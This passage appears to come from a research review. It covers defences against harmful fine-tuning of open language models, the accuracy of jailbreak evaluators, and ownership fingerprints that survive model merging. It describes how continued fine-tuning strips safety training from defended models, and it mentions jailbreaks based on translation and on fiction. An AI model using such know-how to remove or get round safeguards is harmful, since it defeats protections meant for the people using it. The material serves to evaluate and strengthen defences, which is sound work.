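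Fine-tuning services can also intervene during training. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that first makes the model harder to alter with harmful examples, then gives such examples less weight during the customer's fine-tuning. The paper reports that this counters harmful fine-tuning and improves performance on the customer's own task. Like SSRD, the full method requires the provider to control the training.

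Open models are harder to protect, and their defences have improved mostly against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and attacks could raise every model to at least 0.74 while preserving most of its ability. The most effective defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%.

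Carefully tuning a defence helped when the attacker used little training and few harmful examples. In the best case, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness with the same tuned defences was still 0.82 or higher.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined one reason for this. They reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes or trains only briefly, but someone who has the parameters can keep training. The team applied six of the defences to four models, including the Llama-2 model from Gong's paper, and continued the same attack for longer. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. One defence kept Zephyr, another open model, at a very low level of harmfulness throughout, but that version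 was much less capable.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a newer method that trains against longer attacks. PATCHER simulates a long harmful fine-tuning run and records how the parameters shift. It then trains the model to give safe answers even after a shift of the same size and direction, and repeats the process with a new simulation.

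On a small Qwen model, the ASR after one attack was 18% with PATCHER and 56% with ordinary safety training. Three earlier defences did worse than ordinary safety training in that test. However, the paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from one of the three datasets it used for attacks. With another dataset, the ASR on the same set of test questions still reached 71% with PATCHER, against 76% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER is progress, but how much it helps depends heavily on what data the attacker trains on.

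Casper and colleagues similarly note that developers often report defences that withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more, but when other researchers test them, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. One alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns it. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps.

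Filtering works best for whole technical subjects, such as weapons-related biology, and does little to make refusals last. A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it if someone supplies the right document. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

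## Two group studies: judging jailbreaks and tracing merged models

Gong was a middle author on the group's two 2024 papers, so they are weaker evidence of Gong's own ideas than FigStep and Safety Misalignment are. Delong Ran led JailbreakEval, and Tianshuo Cong led the study of merged models.

### Four kinds of safety evaluator

The group judged answers by hand in the FigStep paper and used a model as the judge in the Safety Misalignment paper. For *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers on jailbreaks from May 2023 to April 2024. They found no agreed method for judging answers, but almost all the papers used one or more of four kinds of safety evaluator.

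Human verdicts are the usual standard of truth because they come closest to human values, but they are slow and expensive to collect. One team paid its annotators $27.50 an hour.

String matching is the crudest method. A program looks for phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts the answer as a successful jailbreak if it finds none. The method costs almost nothing to run, which helps explain why it was the second most common. But the program also counts nonsense and refusals worded in other ways as successes.

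Chat models can judge answers if a researcher gives them instructions. Closed models such as GPT-4 cost less than human judges and are more accurate than string matching, but their verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, and the company may update the model between experiments. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model such as Llama Guard, so it doesn't change between experiments.

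Text classifiers need no instructions and return a label or a score. Companies offer some as moderation services. These are convenient, but they check for openly harmful language, so they can miss a polite answer that helps with a harmful request. Open classifiers are cheap and flexible, though they may do badly on answers unlike those in their training data.

Ran and colleagues put 20 automatic evaluators into one toolkit, with an option to have several of them vote. They presented it as a poster at NDSS 2025, with Gong as the contact person.

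### How accurate they were

The team tested the evaluators on 5,000 answers that people had labelled, 4,000 from the Safe-RLHF dataset and 1,000 from the JAILJUDGE dataset. The table shows some of the results, with the Safe-RLHF figure first in each cell. Recall is the share of harmful answers that an evaluator flags, and precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
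|---|---|---|---|
| String matching (a typical list) | 60% / 75% | 95% / 85% | 59% / 56% |
| OpenAI chat model (best instructions) | 79% / 90% | 69% / 75% | 93% / 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75% / 84% | 61% / 79% | 93% / 72% |
| BeaverTails classifier | 89% / 82% | 87% / 58% | 93% / 81% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 47% / 68% | 9% / 3% | 93% / 46% |
| Vote of five evaluators | 81% / 86% | 70% / 70% | 95% / 82% |

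Accuracy in the full results ranged from 42% to 90%, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 47%. The 42% came from a string matcher that flagged almost nothing in Safe-RLHF, so it was right about the safe answers and wrong about the harmful ones. About 58% of that dataset was therefore harmful, and calling every answer harmful would have been 58% accurate. The other string matchers were only 59% to 62% accurate. They caught most harmful answers, but mainly because they flagged nearly everything.

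No evaluator was best on both datasets. The BeaverTails classifier did best on Safe-RLHF but missed 42% of the harmful answers in JAILJUDGE. Several of the researchers who built that classifier also built Safe-RLHF, which may have given it an advantage there. The vote came second on both datasets, and Ran and colleagues suspect that its weaker members hurt its performance.

These errors can change an attack's reported success rate a great deal. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an attack produces 100 answers, of which 40 are really harmful:

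- Evaluator A catches 38 of the 40 and wrongly flags 24 safe answers. Its recall is 95%, its precision is 61%, and it reports an ASR of 62%.
- Evaluator B catches 28 of the 40 and wrongly flags 2 safe answers. Its recall is 70%, its precision is 93%, and it reports an ASR of 30%.

In general,

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{true ASR} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

Applying this formula to the real figures for Safe-RLHF, where the true rate was about 58%, shows that string matching would give a rate of roughly 93% for the same answers, the OpenAI chat model 43% and the moderation service 6%. An evaluator can also get the overall rate right while misjudging many individual answers, if its false alarms and misses cancel out.

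If every attack had the same recall and precision, a bad evaluator would at least rank them correctly. Later work shows that they don't.

### Evaluators in 2025 and 2026

Many newer evaluators check whether an answer does what the request asked, and not just whether the model refused. StrongREJECT, for example, comes with scoring instructions as well as questions. A judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

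$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal always gets zero, and so does an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this approach with two older ones on eight attacks and three open models. An attack that relied on translation had an ASR of 96.0% by string matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a Qwen3 model with StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The team read 50 of the answers and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

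The classifier wasn't more lenient on every attack, though. It gave another attack, based on fiction, a success rate of zero, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so it is unclear which was more accurate.

Chat models with good instructions can also be unreliable judges. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, and the ASR of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their judges were small models, so larger ones might agree more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that model judges become unreliable when the attack, the tested model or the data changes.

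Davis and colleagues propose a method that breaks the judgment into smaller steps:

1. A model sees only the answer and works out what request it would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer merely repeats or refuses.
2. A model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. A model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
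4. The answer counts as a successful jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

This cut the 82-point spread to 12 points and came closest to human labels on average. It misses some real jailbreaks, especially when the answer is too incomplete to reveal the request. It is therefore better for checking a claimed jailbreak than for showing that a model is safe.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, so even a perfect evaluator wouldn't make them all comparable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 20% of the time would succeed on 67% of questions under FigStep's rule of five attempts. More attempts also give an unreliable evaluator more chances to count a failure as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each harmful request 100 times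 without a jailbreak, the ASR was 100% by string matching and 50% according to the Qwen3 judge.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if both estimate the same thing and the evaluator measures it accurately. JailbreakEval addresses only the second condition, since it evaluates answers that have already been collected.

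### Marks of ownership

The other paper, *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), deals with a different kind of misuse, in which someone combines the parameters of two open models and presents the result as their own work. It won the best paper award at LAMPS, a workshop on the safety and privacy of large models at the 2024 ACM computer security conference (CCS).

The simplest kind of merging in the study is task arithmetic. It starts with two models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, that developers have fine-tuned from the same base model. Subtracting the base's parameters from each shows what the fine-tuning changed, and the merged model adds a weighted mix of these changes to the base:

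$$M = M_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(M_1 - M_{\text{base}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(M_2 - M_{\text{base}}).$$

A second method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes. Where the two models changed a parameter in opposite directions, it picks one direction and drops the change in the other. Either method can be combined with DARE, which randomly discards some changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. All of these took under two minutes on one graphics processor.

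Cong, He and colleagues tested two ways for an owner to mark a model, a watermark and a fingerprint. People often run models in a compressed form, with rounded parameters, and the watermark relies on this rounding. Many slightly different numbers round to the same value, so a developer can alter the full-precision model without altering the compressed one. The marked model worked normally when compressed, but in full precision it printed a message saying that the watermark was active. For the fingerprint, the owner trains the model to give a fixed, unlikely reply to certain secret inputs, then tries those inputs on any suspicious model.

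The team marked Llama-2-7B-Chat and merged it with WizardMath, a mathematics model, using four methods and nine proportions. They measured refusals on 50 harmful questions, accuracy on 50 mathematics problems and how often the mark appeared. Before merging, the watermark appeared in 98% of checks and the fingerprint in 100%.

They counted a merge as good if it kept at least 70% of Llama's refusal rate and 70% of WizardMath's accuracy. In good merges, the watermark appeared at most 22.5% of the time, while the fingerprint appeared every time. The watermark survived in some other merges, but many of those models were useless and printed the watermark message instead of answers. It probably failed elsewhere because it makes only small changes to the parameters, which averaging easily overwhelms.

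The team used only eight secret inputs, so the evidence for the fingerprint is weaker than "every time" suggests. They also measured refusals by string matching, with a list that included "illegal" and "Hello!", so the line between good and bad merges is rough. That line matters because the fingerprint disappeared completely from task-arithmetic merges that were 10% to 30% Llama. Those merges refused too few harmful questions to count as good, but someone who wanted only the model's mathematical ability might not care.

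### Whether later results conflict

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *MergePrint*, reporting that existing fingerprints an owner can check just by querying the model "fail to survive model merging". They tested two such fingerprints, including the one Cong and colleagues had found to survive. They described the question as unexplored and didn't cite the earlier study.

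In their main experiment, they put the fingerprint in WizardMath. In an appendix, they put it in Llama instead, as Cong and colleagues had, and the two groups' results then mostly agreed. The table shows how often the fingerprint appeared.

| Share of the marked model | Llama, task arithmetic (Cong) | Llama, task arithmetic (Yamabe) | Llama, TIES (Cong) | Llama, TIES (Yamabe) | WizardMath, TIES (Yamabe) |
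|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 36% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 15% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The two teams' results differ greatly only when models are merged in equal shares with task arithmetic. Yamabe and colleagues required the secret reply at the very start of the output, while Cong and colleagues accepted it anywhere, which may explain part of the gap.

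So the studies' main conclusions conflict much more than their data do. Under TIES, a fingerprint's survival depends mostly on which model carries it. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that a fingerprint lasts better in a model whose abilities also survive merging. The Tsinghua results fit this suggestion. When unmarked models were merged with Llama's share set at only 10%, the TIES merge still refused 60% of harmful questions, compared with 12% under task arithmetic, so Llama evidently had more influence than its nominal share indicated.

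*CTCC* (2025) adds another case, in which the same fingerprint held up fairly well under task arithmetic but failed under TIES. One pair of models is therefore too little evidence to conclude that fingerprints survive merging. That conclusion may also be too optimistic for ordinary use. According to 2026 research listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, task arithmetic is the only merging method that reliably improves modern language models, and in both teams' tests the fingerprint disappeared under that method at low shares.

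### Marks that last, and models that resist merging

MergePrint's fingerprint is much more durable. During training, Yamabe and colleagues repeatedly diluted the marked model with its base, keeping only 10% of its changes, and trained it to give the secret reply anyway. When they put the fingerprint in WizardMath, it appeared in every check, even when the merged model was only 10% WizardMath. Marking a model took under ten minutes.

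The method failed in some TIES merges of Mistral-based models, but these had also lost most of the marked model's mathematical ability, so a thief would have gained little. It also doesn't work when someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers, because ordinary answers never contain the secret reply.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, applied a similar idea to a different kind of watermark, a statistical pattern in the words a model writes. Cong and colleagues had noted that merging can't remove such a pattern if software adds it as the model writes, but users of an open model can switch that software off. Training the pattern into the parameters solves this problem but makes the watermark vulnerable to merging.

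Scharff and colleagues therefore mixed the model with an unmarked copy at every training step and trained the mixture to keep the pattern. With one merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a false alarm rate of 1%. An owner might want both this watermark, which shows where a piece of text came from, and a fingerprint, which identifies the model itself.

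Another option is to make merging fail. In *Do Not Merge My Model!*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) present MergeBarrier, which alters a model so that mixing its parameters with those of a related model gives poor results. They report almost no loss of accuracy in the protected model. The method would also stop honest users from merging the model, so it suits developers who want to share a model but forbid merging.

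Cong and colleagues wanted merging to become a standard test for ownership marks, and it largely has. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the tests a fingerprint should undergo. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a new fingerprint at nine merging proportions, much as the Tsinghua group did. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a fingerprint that perfectly separated marked from unmarked models at every proportion tested, while one older method did no better than chance. That test used only simple averaging of two versions of one small model, so it doesn't settle how much the result depends on the models and the merging method, a question on which the earlier studies disagreed.
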